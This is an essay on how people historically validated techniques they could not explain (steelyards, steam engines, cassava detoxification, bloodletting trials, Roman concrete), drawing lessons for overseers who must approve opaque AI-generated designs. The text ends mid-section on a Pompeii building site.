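# How people have judged techniques they could not explain, and what this teaches about AI-generated designs

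## Techniques that worked before anyone could explain them

For most of history, people built, smelted, farmed and healed by methods without knowing why they worked, or with the wrong explanation. They still had to decide which methods to trust, and over the centuries they found several ways to do so, from relying on long use to counting deaths. People who must approve AI-generated designs now face the same choice. These designs are devices, molecules, programs or proofs that come mainly from an automated search or an AI model, and often nobody can follow the reasons behind them.

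The steelyard, an early and simple case, is a balance with unequal arms, on which a small counterweight far from the pivot holds up a heavy load close to it. Greek craftsmen were making steelyards in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, before Archimedes and other mathematicians proved the law of the lever, on which the instrument depends. *Ancient practice sans theory*, a Harvard Gazette article on the work of the classicist Mark Schiefsky, gives his example of a trader who wants to weigh a 100-pound slab of meat without carrying a 100-pound counterweight. Craftsmen had their own rules for building and calibrating a scale that solved this problem, and they improved the scale by using it over their working lives.

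Five terms are useful for describing the parts of such a case. A *technique* is a repeatable way of getting a result, such as the maker's rule for dividing the beam. A *theory* is a general account of why techniques work, from which people can predict new cases. According to the law of the lever, for example, two loads balance when weight times distance from the pivot is the same on both sides, so 100 pounds hung 2 inches out will balance 10 pounds hung 20 inches out. The same calculation works for a crowbar. A *mechanism* is the chain of causes by which one technique produces its result. In the steelyard, the load pulls the short arm down, and the user slides the counterweight outward until its turning effect matches the load's and the beam comes level. A *rationale* is the set of reasons for a design's form. The steelyard's pivot sits close to the hook so that one light counterweight can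 balance heavy goods. *Validation* is any procedure by which people decide whether they may rely on a technique or product. A market inspector who knew nothing about levers could validate a steelyard by hanging known weights on the hook and checking the marks.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr similarly distinguishes prescriptive knowledge, meaning recipes, drawings and instructions, from propositional knowledge, meaning regularities in nature that show why the recipes work. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) summarises his account, in which invention before the Industrial Revolution drew mainly on recipes. People could use these recipes but had trouble building on them, and some spent their effort trying to build perpetual-motion machines or make gold.

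### Three ways an explanation can be missing

Late medieval organ builders had no science of acoustics. They cut and arranged pipes by trial and error until they had stops that exploit overtones, the higher tones that sound along with a note. Father Marin Mersenne was the first to begin identifying those overtones one by one, more than a century later (Cohen, 2009, *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*).

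In 1615 the French engineer Salomon de Caus published a design for a fountain that ran on sunlight, with a false explanation of how it refilled. The sun warmed copper vessels partly full of water, and the expanding air pushed water out through a spout. At night the vessels cooled, the pressure inside them fell, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed in fresh water from a cistern through a one-way valve. De Caus thought the vessels refilled because nature does not permit empty space. Anton Howes, in *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier*, thinks de Caus built at least one working model, because de Caus's book includes a recipe for a cement that would hold glass lenses to hot copper without melting.

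In the later eighteenth century, the English engineer John Smeaton wanted to get more work out of the atmospheric steam engine, in which air pressure drives a piston. The theory of air pressure was known and correct, but he could not use it to work out the best proportions for the engine's parts. He therefore changed one quantity at a time, held the others fixed, and doubled the share of the fuel's energy that the engine turned into work, from about 0.5 to about 1 percent by Cohen's figures. Engineers can be in the same position with machine-designed chips, knowing the physics of circuits well but unable to say why a given layout performs as it does.

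Makers who left writings usually offered some explanation of their devices. Giambattista della Porta, who showed in the sixteenth century how a heated flask draws up water as it cools, called the effect natural magic. Cornelis Drebbel, who built a clock that rewound itself as the air warmed and cooled, believed he had harnessed the perpetual motion of the universe. Most craftsmen wrote nothing, so nobody can say how typical these two were. Since both devices worked, their makers' explanations cannot have been what made them trustworthy. De Caus had good grounds for confidence in his fountain to the extent that he had watched the vessels refill.

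A false explanation does more harm when people go beyond what they have tried. If nature forbids a vacuum, there is no obvious limit to how high suction can lift water. In 1630 Giovanni Battista Baliani could not get a tall copper siphon to work and wrote to Galileo to ask why. Galileo wrongly answered that the column of water breaks under its own weight, as a rope does. Kaspar Kalthoff and William Petty, who hoped to drain mines by condensing steam, could not raise water above about 34 feet either. Evangelista Torricelli found a better answer in 1644. Howes recounts in *The origins of the steam engine* that Torricelli repeated the test with mercury and reasoned that the atmosphere pushes a liquid up until the two weights balance. Mercury is about 13.6 times as dense as water, so this explanation correctly predicts that it stops at about 30 inches.

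People who used suction pumps found that they could not raise water more than 34 feet before anyone could explain why. That height was the limit of the technique's *operating range*, the conditions under which people have shown it to work. Torricelli's theory let them predict the range for a liquid they had not yet pumped.

### Trying a technique and testing a theory

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that when people had no explanation for a technique, or a false one, much of their trust in it rested on experiment. In *Experiments*, Hansson (2015) calls an experiment directly action-guiding when it meets two conditions. The outcome must be something people want, such as a larger harvest or less pain, and the thing they try must be something they might also do outside the experiment to get it. To find out whether X achieves Y, they do X and see whether Y occurs. He calls the other kind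 of experiment epistemic. For example, a physicist who measures the wavelength of some radiation wants to learn how the reaction works and doesn't prefer one wavelength over another.

*Experiments Before Science* (Hansson, 2015) describes two similar experiments with different purposes. An engineer who needs an acid-resistant material leaves two candidates in strong acid for two months, weighs them, and picks the one that lost less weight. A scientist does the same with two pieces of iron, one containing a little niobium, to test a hypothesis about chemical bonding. Combined with an accepted theory, the hypothesis implies that niobium will protect the metal. The engineer's conclusion doesn't depend on what she believes about chemistry, but the scientist's result supports the hypothesis only if the accepted theory is correct.

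Hansson concedes that the engineer needs some theory too, since she must assume that nature is regular enough for the next batch to behave like the last. She may need more theory than that. If the part has to last twenty years in warmer acid, two months of weighing are not enough to show that it will, and she needs either more trials or an understanding of corrosion. Hansson treats this difference between the conditions of the trial and the conditions of use as a separate weakness, which he calls unrealism. It is probably the method's most serious weakness for anyone who has no rationale to rely on.

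The other errors can affect both kinds of experiment equally. One is variability. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Su Song proposed testing ginseng by having two people run, one with it and one without, and seeing who lost breath first, but the loser might have been the worse runner. His Persian contemporary Avicenna, discussing a purgative plant, required people to see the effect many times before ruling out chance. Another error is *confounding*, where the compared groups differ in something besides the technique that could explain the result. Expectations also distort results. A farmer who favours one of two crops may water it more without noticing, and may then judge it healthier than the other.

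To find out whether X brings about Y, people must both do X and refrain from it under similar circumstances, and compare the results, unless they already know that Y will not happen by itself. The cases without X are the *comparison group*. Farmers worked out this method without help from science. The Mende people of Sierra Leone have a word, *hungoo*, for a trial that can consist of planting two kinds of seed in adjacent rows and comparing the output. Repetition, comparison and deliberately varying ingredients all seem to be older than science. As far as Hansson could establish, randomisation (letting chance decide which cases get the treatment) and blinding (keeping participants or judges from knowing which cases got it) came later, from science.

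Farmers' trials are also limited by the difficulty of choosing what to test, which better controls would not remove. A test can be sound with very little theory behind it, but *Farmers and scientists experiments complement each other* (2019), the Swedish agricultural university SLU's summary of later work by Hansson, notes that people who do not know what causes a plant disease have trouble forming plausible hypotheses about what to try.

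### Whether craft came before science

Hansson argues that farmers and craftspeople ran experiments thousands of years before scientists did. The evidence is indirect, because craftspeople rarely kept records, but some of it is good. Between the eighth and eleventh centuries, glassmakers at Raqqa in Syria made several kinds of glass to very uniform recipes and one kind whose composition varied widely, in a pattern that suggests they were systematically varying the proportions of the main ingredients. Careless mixing could also produce a wide spread, but it would be odd for the same workshops to be careless about only one product. The evidence from Egyptian bronze is weaker. The oldest surviving instruction for making bronze as hard as possible prescribes 88 percent copper and 12 percent tin. The argument that the Egyptians found this ratio through systematic trials is mainly that they had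 no theory to derive it from and arrived at it fairly quickly.

Medicine is an exception. Hansson found no experiments from before the modern era that directly tested whether a treatment for disease worked. He suspects that religion and ideology influenced ideas about health more than ideas about farming or building. He acknowledges that he may have missed some experiments, or that records of them may not have survived.

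The steam engine is the favourite example of practice leading theory. According to a well-worn saying, the steam engine did more for science than science did for the steam engine. Today in Science History's *Science owes more to the steam engine* reports that the saying is attributed to the physiologist Lawrence Joseph Henderson, but without a reliable source. The dates give the saying some support. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, had an engine working near Birmingham in 1712. Ferguson's *The Origins of the Steam Engine* dates a clear understanding of the engine's thermodynamics (the theory of heat and work) to around 1860.

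The engine depended on atmospheric pressure as well as heat. Steam at barely more than atmospheric pressure filled a vertical cylinder, while the weight of the pump rods, hanging from the far end of a rocking beam, held the piston up. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. The atmosphere pushed the piston down, the beam lifted the pump rods, and fresh steam let the piston rise again. The first cylinder was 21 inches across, so the piston had an area of about 346 square inches. At a net pressure of half an atmosphere, or roughly 7.3 pounds per square inch, the push came to about 2,500 pounds, enough to lift the ton and a quarter of rods and water that the engine raised 14 times a minute.

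Ferguson therefore rejects the saying. Torricelli and Pascal had established that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and Otto von Guericke, Christiaan Huygens and Denis Papin had looked for ways to make it do work. In 1690 Papin published a design for a cylinder in which condensing steam would leave a vacuum under the piston. Ferguson calls this sequence of ideas indispensable to Newcomen. Cohen goes further, arguing that nobody could have built the engine without it. He accepts that a machine can exploit a principle its maker does not know, as the organ stops did. But he finds it inconceivable that anyone would arrive by trial and error at a boiler, a cylinder, a piston and a regular cycle of condensation without knowing that a vacuum was possible. His argument has some force, because the parts of Newcomen's engine do nothing useful until they all work together, whereas an organ builder can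 hear the effect of each pipe he cuts.

But being unable to imagine something is a weak argument against it, and Howes has evidence on the other side. De Caus's fountain used cooling and air pressure to raise water almost three decades before Torricelli, though the theory behind it denied that a vacuum could exist. Thomas Savery's pump, patented in 1698, sucked up water by condensing steam and had no piston, so it owed little to the work that led from von Guericke to Papin. Howes thinks somebody could eventually have got from Savery's pump to an engine like Newcomen's, and he is no longer sure the science was necessary. Ferguson agrees that Savery's pump descended from devices like de Caus's, but he regards it as a wholly different line of development from Newcomen's engine. The dispute is about whether anyone would have moved from Savery's pump to an engine with a piston without knowing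 that air has weight, and no surviving document can settle it.

Newcomen left no account of his reasoning, and two contemporaries who wrote about the engine gave him little credit for any. John Theophilus Desaguliers put almost every improvement down to chance, and the Swedish engineer Marten Triewald credited God, working through "ignorant folk". Ferguson distrusts both accounts, and Triewald also reported that Newcomen worked on the machine for ten years. The engine came before thermodynamics, but it seems most likely that the new physics of air pressure and the vacuum shaped it, by whatever route that knowledge reached Dartmouth. Nobody has shown that the knowledge was necessary to build it.

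Even so, much of the engine's form had no basis in theory. According to Triewald, Newcomen first cooled the cylinder from outside with a water jacket, until water leaked in by accident and condensed the steam so violently that the piston smashed the bottom of the cylinder. Spraying water inside became the standard method and raised the speed from three or four strokes a minute to twelve or more. The historian Lynn White, quoted second-hand by Quotewise, argued that Newcomen cannot have worked from the science of his day, because his engine had to cope with air dissolved in water and scientists did not yet know that air dissolves. His argument shows at most that theory did not supply every part of the design.

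Good theory without trials also had a poor record. Cohen surveyed about a dozen crafts that seventeenth-century mathematicians tried to improve, including gunnery, river control and draining land by windmill. Practitioners mostly saw no reason to change what they did. He thinks this was mainly because the mathematicians had underestimated how messy the real world is.

### The decision

The owners of flooding mines could not wait until 1860 for an explanation of the steam engine. Their engine seemed to work, but nobody could tell them why it burned so much coal or whether a larger one would behave the same way. In the terms used for AI-generated designs, a mine owner was an *overseer*, the person or body that must accept or refuse a design and is responsible for the decision. A Roman official who had to accept or refuse a concrete vault was also an overseer, as was a parent whose doctor offered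 smallpox inoculation.

An overseer who has a technique that seems to work, but no rationale for it, can accept it, restrict it or refuse it. Accepting it means relying on it in conditions that nobody has tried. Refusing it means going without its benefits, which for the mine owner meant a flooded mine. Restricting it to its operating range seems prudent, but without a rationale the overseer has only trials and past experience to show where that range ends.

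## Long use as evidence: cassava processing and bloodletting

Often, all we know about past experience with a technique is that people have used it for a long time. Over centuries, a practice has many chances to fail, and its users have many chances to drop it. How much its survival proves depends on whether they would have noticed a failure and whether they had tried anything else. The best-known case for trusting tradition is bitter cassava, a poisonous root that Amazonian peoples make safe to eat through a long routine. But bloodletting also lasted about two thousand years, and the first careful count of its results in pneumonia was unfavorable.

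### Copying a routine nobody can explain

Cassava, or manioc, stores a cyanide compound called linamarin in its cells, separately from the enzyme that breaks it down. When an insect chews the root or a cook grates it, the two mix and the root begins to give off hydrogen cyanide, so grating lets the poison escape before anyone eats. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. They could grow less toxic varieties, but *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* suggests that the toxic ones are worth the extra work because they yield more.

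The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this routine famous in a chapter of *The Secret of Our Success*, which the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* excerpts at length. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea from a badly prepared meal, but in bitter varieties it leaves enough cyanide to cause goitre or nerve damage after years of eating. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the routine is meant to remove the bitter taste, and drops the steps that seem unnecessary. Her food tastes fine and she has more time for her children. Her family falls ill years or decades later, and she is unlikely to connect the illness with the change.

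If nobody could work out the routine, people must have arrived at it in some other way, and Henrich argues that they did so by copying one another. Households prepare food differently, whether by accident, habit or experiment, and neighbours and children imitate the families that do better. Learners can't tell which of a successful person's habits made the difference, so they copy most of them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) quotes Henrich's example of a basketball star who might owe his success to off-season practice, his sleep schedule or a taste for carrots. Over time, more people copy the better routines, so the usual routine improves without anyone knowing why.

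Psychologists have observed this kind of copying in experiments where they show a participant how to get a toy or snack out of a box and include some steps that plainly do nothing. Children and adults copy the useless steps too, even when they are alone and even after the experimenter has told them not to. Such copying would preserve a useless or harmful step just as well as a detoxification routine, so the survival of a whole routine is weak evidence that any one part of it works.

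Copying healthy people also works only if differences in health are noticeable. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, object that most of the Tukanoan routine makes an obvious difference. The steps up to boiling remove most of the cyanide, and a cook who skips them gets bitter food and a sick family. Only the last two days of waiting remove poison that nobody can taste. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, whether the wait did anything else. She replied that it ferments the dough, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer.

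The Tukanoans may therefore keep the wait because they like the bread. Mercier and Morin concede that people may have acquired the taste by eating what everyone around them ate, and they suggest testing this by giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. If they are right about the taste, long use is good evidence that the wait improves the bread, and it removes the last cyanide only by luck.

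### Where the plant travelled without the steps

Portuguese traders brought cassava from Brazil to Africa in the sixteenth century, according to Nweke's *The Cassava Transformation in Africa*, or in the early seventeenth, according to Henrich. Henrich treats this as a natural test of his argument, because the traders brought the plant without the methods for processing it. Centuries later, many Africans still had cyanide in their blood or urine. Some groups had developed effective methods, but these were spreading slowly.

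The African record is more mixed than this. In southern Nigeria, people at first adopted cassava cautiously because they knew it was toxic, and it became a staple as they copied methods from South America, according to the United Nations University's *Food/Nutrition System of a Cassava-Dependent Culture in Southern Nigeria*. The Australian National University's *Konzo and Cassava* compares how much of the root's cyanide different African methods leave behind:

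| Method | What people do | Cyanide left |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-drying | Peel, dry whole or in large pieces, pound | 25–33% |
| Heap fermentation | Peel, cut, leave in a heap for 3–5 days, dry, pound | 12.5–16.5% |
| Gari | Grate, store in a bag for 2–3 days, press, roast | 1.8–2.4% |

Konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs, mostly affects children and young women in poor villages that live on bitter cassava. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, counted 6,788 cases in papers published up to 2009, while unofficial reports put the number in the Democratic Republic of Congo alone at 100,000 in 2000. They attribute poor processing in affected areas to people taking shortcuts in established methods when drought, crop failure or cassava sales leave them short of food. In Kahemba, a Congolese district where konzo prevalence has reportedly reached 20 percent in some villages, the recommended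 soaking lasts three to four nights. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* also describes shortcuts there during drought or heavy trade.

In a comment on Mercier and Morin's essay, a reader quotes Hans Rosling, a doctor who investigated an outbreak in Mozambique in 1981. Rosling recalled that everyone there had always known cassava needed three days of processing. But the harvest had failed and the price of processed cassava was the highest ever, so farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. They knew the technique but were too hungry to carry it out, which is a different failure from the one Henrich describes.

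A method that is safe in normal years can also fail in a drought, which raises the cyanide in the roots two to four times. Heap fermentation leaves about 15 percent of the cyanide, so if the roots contain three times the usual amount, the flour will hold about 45 percent of what a normal root contains. That is more than sun-drying leaves in an ordinary year. A family could follow every step its grandparents followed and still be poisoned, and many years of safe use in normal rainfall would not have revealed the danger.

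Konzo appears after several weeks of a high-cyanide diet, much sooner than the illnesses in Henrich's story. Anyone can see it, yet people still failed to connect it with food. Health workers in Mozambique at first blamed a virus, and in the Congo some people took the disease for divine punishment or sorcery. Other harms are harder to notice. Tropical ataxic neuropathy, which causes numbness, unsteady walking and loss of vision, usually develops over months or years, and occurs even among some poor Nigerians who eat gari. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports impaired thinking in children from konzo areas who do not have konzo. Parents could hardly detect this by comparing their children with neighbours' children, who eat the same food.

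Diet complicates the comparison between continents. The body needs sulphur from protein to turn cyanide into a less harmful substance, and cassava roots provide very little. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in three countries where people of the same ethnic group living only 5 km away, who ate more fish or game, had almost no konzo. Henrich points out that American societies with a long history of eating bitter cassava show no sign of chronic poisoning, and he credits their processing. But people in parts of the Amazon also eat a good deal of fish, as a passage quoted by ECHO notes, so their diet may be part of the reason. Dufour's measurements show that the Tukanoan routine removes cyanide, but we can't tell from the good health of the people who use it how much of the routine they need.

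Maize fits Henrich's account better. Ancient Mexicans soaked it in water with ground, burnt seashells, which prevents a vitamin deficiency. The conquistadors adopted the grain but ignored the soaking. Slate Star Codex cites official figures that, as a result, three million Americans developed deficiency diseases and up to 100,000 died before scientists identified the vitamins in 1937.

### A wheel that improved faster than its makers' understanding

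In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published a laboratory test of whether copying can improve a device that nobody understands. The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could slide in or out. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle, because closer weights make a wheel easier to spin, and on its balance, because an off-centre balance can give it a faster start.

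The researchers arranged French university students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two arrangements, with their times, to the next student. Pay depended on the student's own results and on the successor's. After the five attempts, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to about 25. The best possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 percent of the gap. Scores on the prediction test went from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47.

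In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel and pass it on. Speed rose at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, and 18 received one that covered neither. Inheriting a theory that covered only how the weights were spread led students to try a narrower range of wheels, mostly compact, balanced ones. These students did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about balance, perhaps because they had hardly seen an unbalanced wheel run.

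The flat test scores are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers' 95 percent interval for the change in understanding ran from a loss of 0.34 points per student in the chain to a gain of 0.25. Over four handovers, that allows a gain of a full point on a ten-point test. For *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer, 24-item tests, and added a control group that never handled the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. Osiurak and Reynaud had already argued in *The elephant in the room* that researchers pay too much attention to imitation and teaching and too little to people's ability to reason about physical objects.

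Their result is good evidence that the students learned something. It doesn't show whether understanding produced the faster wheels, because students might also have learned by handling wheels that were already fast. Even in the original experiment, the students did not search at random, and Derex's team acknowledged that good intuitions about balance had sped up the improvement. Improving the wheel was also much easier than working out how to process cassava, because the students got an exact time within half a minute of each attempt, and only the wheel could affect that time.

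People who depend on a technique for food might understand it better than students understand a strange wheel. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study in which Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked skilled bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt with bows in Tanzania, about the trade-offs in making a bow. They compared the answers with the findings of engineers and experimenters, and found that the makers understood some of the trade-offs. GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* reports Harris's conclusion that complete causal understanding is not necessary, but that makers were more likely to understand some key features of the weapons than others. Boyd had also worked on the wheel experiment, as one of those who doubted that understanding was needed. Interviews with living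 makers can't show what their ancestors knew when they improved the bow, but partial knowledge seems a more realistic picture of craft than blind copying or full understanding.

### What apprentices learned

European craftsmen also passed on more than they could explain. Epstein (2005), in *Transferring Technical Knowledge and Innovating in Europe, c.1200-1800*, argues that most of their knowledge was tacit, meaning that a master could show it but not put it fully into words. Guild statutes never specified what a master had to teach, but the guilds supervised the quality of instruction and judged it by the result. From the late thirteenth century, many candidates for master had to make a masterpiece to show their skill.

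Because so much of the knowledge was tacit, people could have a written description of a technique, or even the machine, and still be unable to use it. Epstein argues that no innovation in this period spread through print alone. Dutch paper-beating machines took more than a century to become established in France because it lacked people who could build and repair them. He thinks chemical crafts were especially hard to transfer. A clockmaker can take a foreign clock apart, but a finished piece of glass reveals little about how the furnace was run, and the same recipe may give different results with other ingredients or in other weather. A traveller who eats cassava bread likewise can't tell that making the flour involved two days of waiting.

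A masterpiece was good evidence that a candidate could make the object, but not that he knew which of his habits mattered. Epstein finds that craft rules were of limited use in predicting what would happen when someone started from different rules, so a master who moved to a town with other materials had to rely on judgement and new trials. His customers could usually see whether a clock kept time, but physicians, who also passed their practices from teacher to pupil, had no such clear test of their work.

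### Seventy-seven patients

In early nineteenth-century Paris, the physician François Broussais taught that every fever came from an inflamed organ, and that leeches on the skin near the organ would relieve the inflammation. His followers covered the chests of pneumonia patients with leeches. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, according to Alfredo Morabia's history of the bloodletting controversy for the James Lind Library.

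Pierre Louis, a Paris doctor with a large collection of case records, doubted the theory and counted results. He selected 77 patients who had been in perfect health until they developed the same well-defined form of pneumonia. Morabia and a colleague showed one of Louis's case descriptions to 43 modern chest physicians, who all agreed with his definition of the disease. Louis divided the patients by the day a doctor first bled them.

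| First bleeding | Patients | Average age | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–4 | 41 | 41 | 44% |
| Days 5–9 | 36 | 38 | 25% |

The percentages correspond to 18 deaths among the patients bled early and 9 among those bled late. Louis called the result "startling and apparently absurd". If bleeding cured pneumonia, early bleeding should have saved more people.

He looked for other explanations. The average ages were close, but by his account nearly twice as many patients over fifty were first bled on the first day as later, and he thought this must have greatly affected mortality. He also saw that patients bled late might already have passed the worst of the illness, so he compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference. That check couldn't remove the problem entirely, because anyone who died on the third day without being bled could not have entered the late group.

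Morabia's reanalysis, *P. C. A. Louis and the birth of clinical epidemiology* (1996), finds that among patients who survived, the illness was also about three days shorter in those bled early. Such a figure can mislead even if every count is correct, because deaths change which patients are included in the average. Suppose four patients would recover in 10, 12, 14 and 24 days, an average of 15. If a treatment kills the slowest to recover and has no effect on the rest, the survivors' average falls to 12 days, although nobody recovered sooner. Nobody can tell whether this happened in Louis's wards, but it is one way early bleeding could go with both shorter illnesses and more deaths.

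Morabia found some arithmetic errors in Louis's averages, which had made bleeding look slightly better than it should, but he confirmed the main results. He gives a p-value of 0.07 for the worse outcome in the early group, meaning that if the timing of the bleeding made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. That falls a little short of the usual standard for ruling out chance, and the early group was also older on average, so the figures are poor evidence that early bleeding killed people. They do make it hard to believe that early bleeding saved many.

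Louis concluded that bleeding was useful only within narrow limits, but that doctors should not neglect it in severe inflammation of an important organ. He also preferred the lancet to leeches, without giving figures to support this. Doctors had bled all 77 patients sooner or later, so he had no unbled patients for comparison and could not have found out whether bleeding was better than nothing. His work may not have changed practice much. Morabia considers its influence hard to assess, because Broussais's theories had already lost support when Louis's book came out in 1835.

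### When survival of a practice is evidence

Bloodletting and cassava processing both lasted for many centuries, so long use alone doesn't show whether a practice is sound or harmful. The difference lies in the feedback people got while using the practice and in whether they had alternatives to compare it with.

The feedback has to be visible and come soon enough for people to remember what they did. Bitter cassava tastes bad at once, but its effects on the nerves may take years to appear. A recent attempt to spread a safer method suggests how much this matters. Health workers taught villagers to wet cassava flour before cooking so that more cyanide escapes. In Congolese villages in a region where konzo struck every year, 68 to 94 percent of households took up the method. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that 30 to 40 percent did in two Mozambican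 villages with normal rainfall and few or no new cases, and even fewer in a third. The villages differed in other ways too, but the researchers think women had little reason to do extra work to prevent a disease they were not seeing.

Even quick, visible results are not enough if people can't tell whether the practice caused them. A pneumonia patient recovered or died within weeks, and the doctor saw which. Of Louis's 77 patients, 50 recovered. A doctor who bled everyone would have seen about two in three get well, and could credit the bleeding for the recoveries and blame the disease for the deaths. The patients who later recommended him would all be survivors, so relying on their word would be *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a practice only by the cases that survived. Konzo led people to the opposite mistake, missing a real cause, because most of those who ate the same cassava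 could still walk.

Finally, long use is evidence for a technique only if people have also tried the alternatives. Each student in the wheel experiment tried five arrangements and saw the time for each. Households can find a better way of preparing cassava by copying each other only if some of them prepare it differently. Doctors had two thousand years of practice in when and where to bleed patients, but the alternative they needed to test was not bleeding them at all. Presumably some people with pneumonia were never bled, if only because they couldn't afford a doctor, but none of them were among Louis's 77 cases.

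## Rules, inspection and liability: Roman concrete

The concrete dome of the Pantheon in Rome has stood for about 1,900 years without steel reinforcement. When it was built, Romans had been using concrete for perhaps three centuries, so the people who accepted the dome had no such record to rely on. Chemists have made good progress in explaining why the concrete lasted, but a Roman official's good reasons to trust a new wall had to come from what he could check at the time and what the builder stood to lose if the wall failed.

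### Vitruvius's rules and his reasons for them

Roman builders burned limestone in a kiln to make lime, mixed the lime with water and either sand or volcanic ash, and packed this mortar around lumps of stone or broken tile. The best ash came from the Bay of Naples and made mortar that set even under water. Vitruvius, an architect who wrote *On Architecture* in the first century BC, gave rules that a foreman could apply by hand. Good pit sand crackles when rubbed and leaves no dirt on a white cloth. Lime for walls should come from dense, hard stone. Mortar needs three parts of pit sand to one of lime, or two parts of river or sea sand to one of lime. Harbour works need two parts of ash to one of lime.

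Some of Vitruvius's rules used time as a test. He told builders to quarry stone two years before building and leave it in the open, then put the stones damaged by the weather in the foundations and use the rest above ground. He thought nobody could judge a fired tile by looking at it, so he preferred old roof tiles for walls, because they had already survived storms. Two years of weather exposes the weakest stones, though this doesn't show that the others will last for centuries.

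Vitruvius explained lime in terms of the four elements. In his account, the kiln drives the water and air out of the stone and leaves heat trapped in its empty pores. When water enters, the heat escapes, and the lime binds with the sand as it cools. His evidence was that stone comes out of the kiln the same size but about a third lighter, which he attributed to lost moisture. In fact the stone loses mainly carbon dioxide, and pure limestone loses 44 percent of its weight. He thought volcanic ash worked because underground fire had dried it out too, so that lime and ash soaked up water together and set hard.

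This theory was wrong about the chemistry but right that fire matters. Heat also makes clay reactive, and Vitruvius recommended adding crushed pottery to river or sea sand. According to *Sustainable Mortars for Application in the Cultural Heritage Field*, builders without volcanic ash used ground brick instead, although the mortar was not as good. Others had the ash shipped in. In *Vitruvian binders in Venice*, Dilaria, Ricci and colleagues (2024) identified ash from the Naples area, hundreds of kilometres away, in a first-century cistern now under the Venice lagoon.

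Pliny the Elder, in his first-century encyclopaedia of nature, added that the ash turns to stone in the sea and grows stronger every day. He also reported that old building rules forbade contractors to use lime paste less than three years old, and he credited this rule with preventing cracks in plaster. The rule makes sense because bits of lime that have not fully reacted with water can swell later and damage a painted surface. In the middle of a thick wall, the same bits may be harmless or even useful.

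### How the mortar hardens

In the kiln, limestone (calcium carbonate) gives off carbon dioxide and becomes quicklime (calcium oxide). Quicklime reacts fiercely with water to form slaked lime (calcium hydroxide):

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

CaO + H₂O → Ca(OH)₂ + heat

Slaked lime mixed with ordinary sand hardens slowly as it absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and turns back into calcium carbonate. When volcanic ash is added, its silica and alumina also react with the lime and water to form a strong glue, calcium aluminosilicate hydrate. This reaction needs no air, so the mortar can set under water or deep inside a wall.

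Most scholars had read Vitruvius as saying that builders slaked the lime first and added the ash afterwards. Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023), in *Hot mixing*, argued that builders often mixed quicklime with the ash and then added water, so that the lime slaked inside the mortar. This would heat the mix by 55 to 60°C, and some spots would pass 200°C. The mortar they sampled, from the city wall of Privernum near Rome, contains many white lumps called lime clasts. Earlier researchers had blamed such lumps on bad burning or careless mixing. Seymour and colleagues found that the lumps contain forms of calcium carbonate that tend to appear where water is scarce. They concluded that the heat had dried out the surroundings and stopped the lumps from dissolving.

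They propose that these lumps repair the wall. The lumps are porous and weak, so a crack tends to run through them. Water that seeps in dissolves some of their calcium and carries it along the crack. There it crystallises as calcite, a common form of calcium carbonate, or reacts with leftover ash to make more glue.

To test the idea, the team made cylinders of modern Portland cement, coal ash, sand and water, and added quicklime to some of them. After 28 days they split the cylinders, set the halves half a millimetre apart and ran water through the gap for up to 30 days. The flow began at 10 to 30 litres an hour. In the cylinders with quicklime, calcite filled the crack and the flow fell to almost zero within one to three weeks. A cylinder without quicklime kept leaking. Ordinary concrete can only close cracks up to about 0.2 millimetres wide by itself.

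The result is good evidence that fresh lumps of lime can seal a crack in new concrete, but much weaker evidence about Roman walls, because the binder was a modern cement and the lumps were only weeks old. The lime in an ancient wall turned to carbonate long ago, which should make it less effective, although Seymour and colleagues think the lumps' large surface area helps them dissolve. *Nanolime dispersions as active agents in self-healing lime mortars* reports calcite-filled cracks in Byzantine monuments and a Moroccan mosque, so crack sealing is not unique to Roman concrete.

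Another of the team's measurements shows that short trials can mislead. After 90 days, a second concrete mix had shrunk 9 percent less with quicklime than without it, but after a year the difference was under 1 percent.

### The building site at Pompeii

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it buried a house in Pompeii where builders were still at work. The city had been under repair since an earthquake in 62. Archaeologists who excavated the house in 2023 found stacks of roof tiles, an axe, plumb bobs, a lead weight of the kind used on balances, and heaps of dry building material. *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology* (Vaserman, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) compares one of these heaps with mortar from four places in the house.

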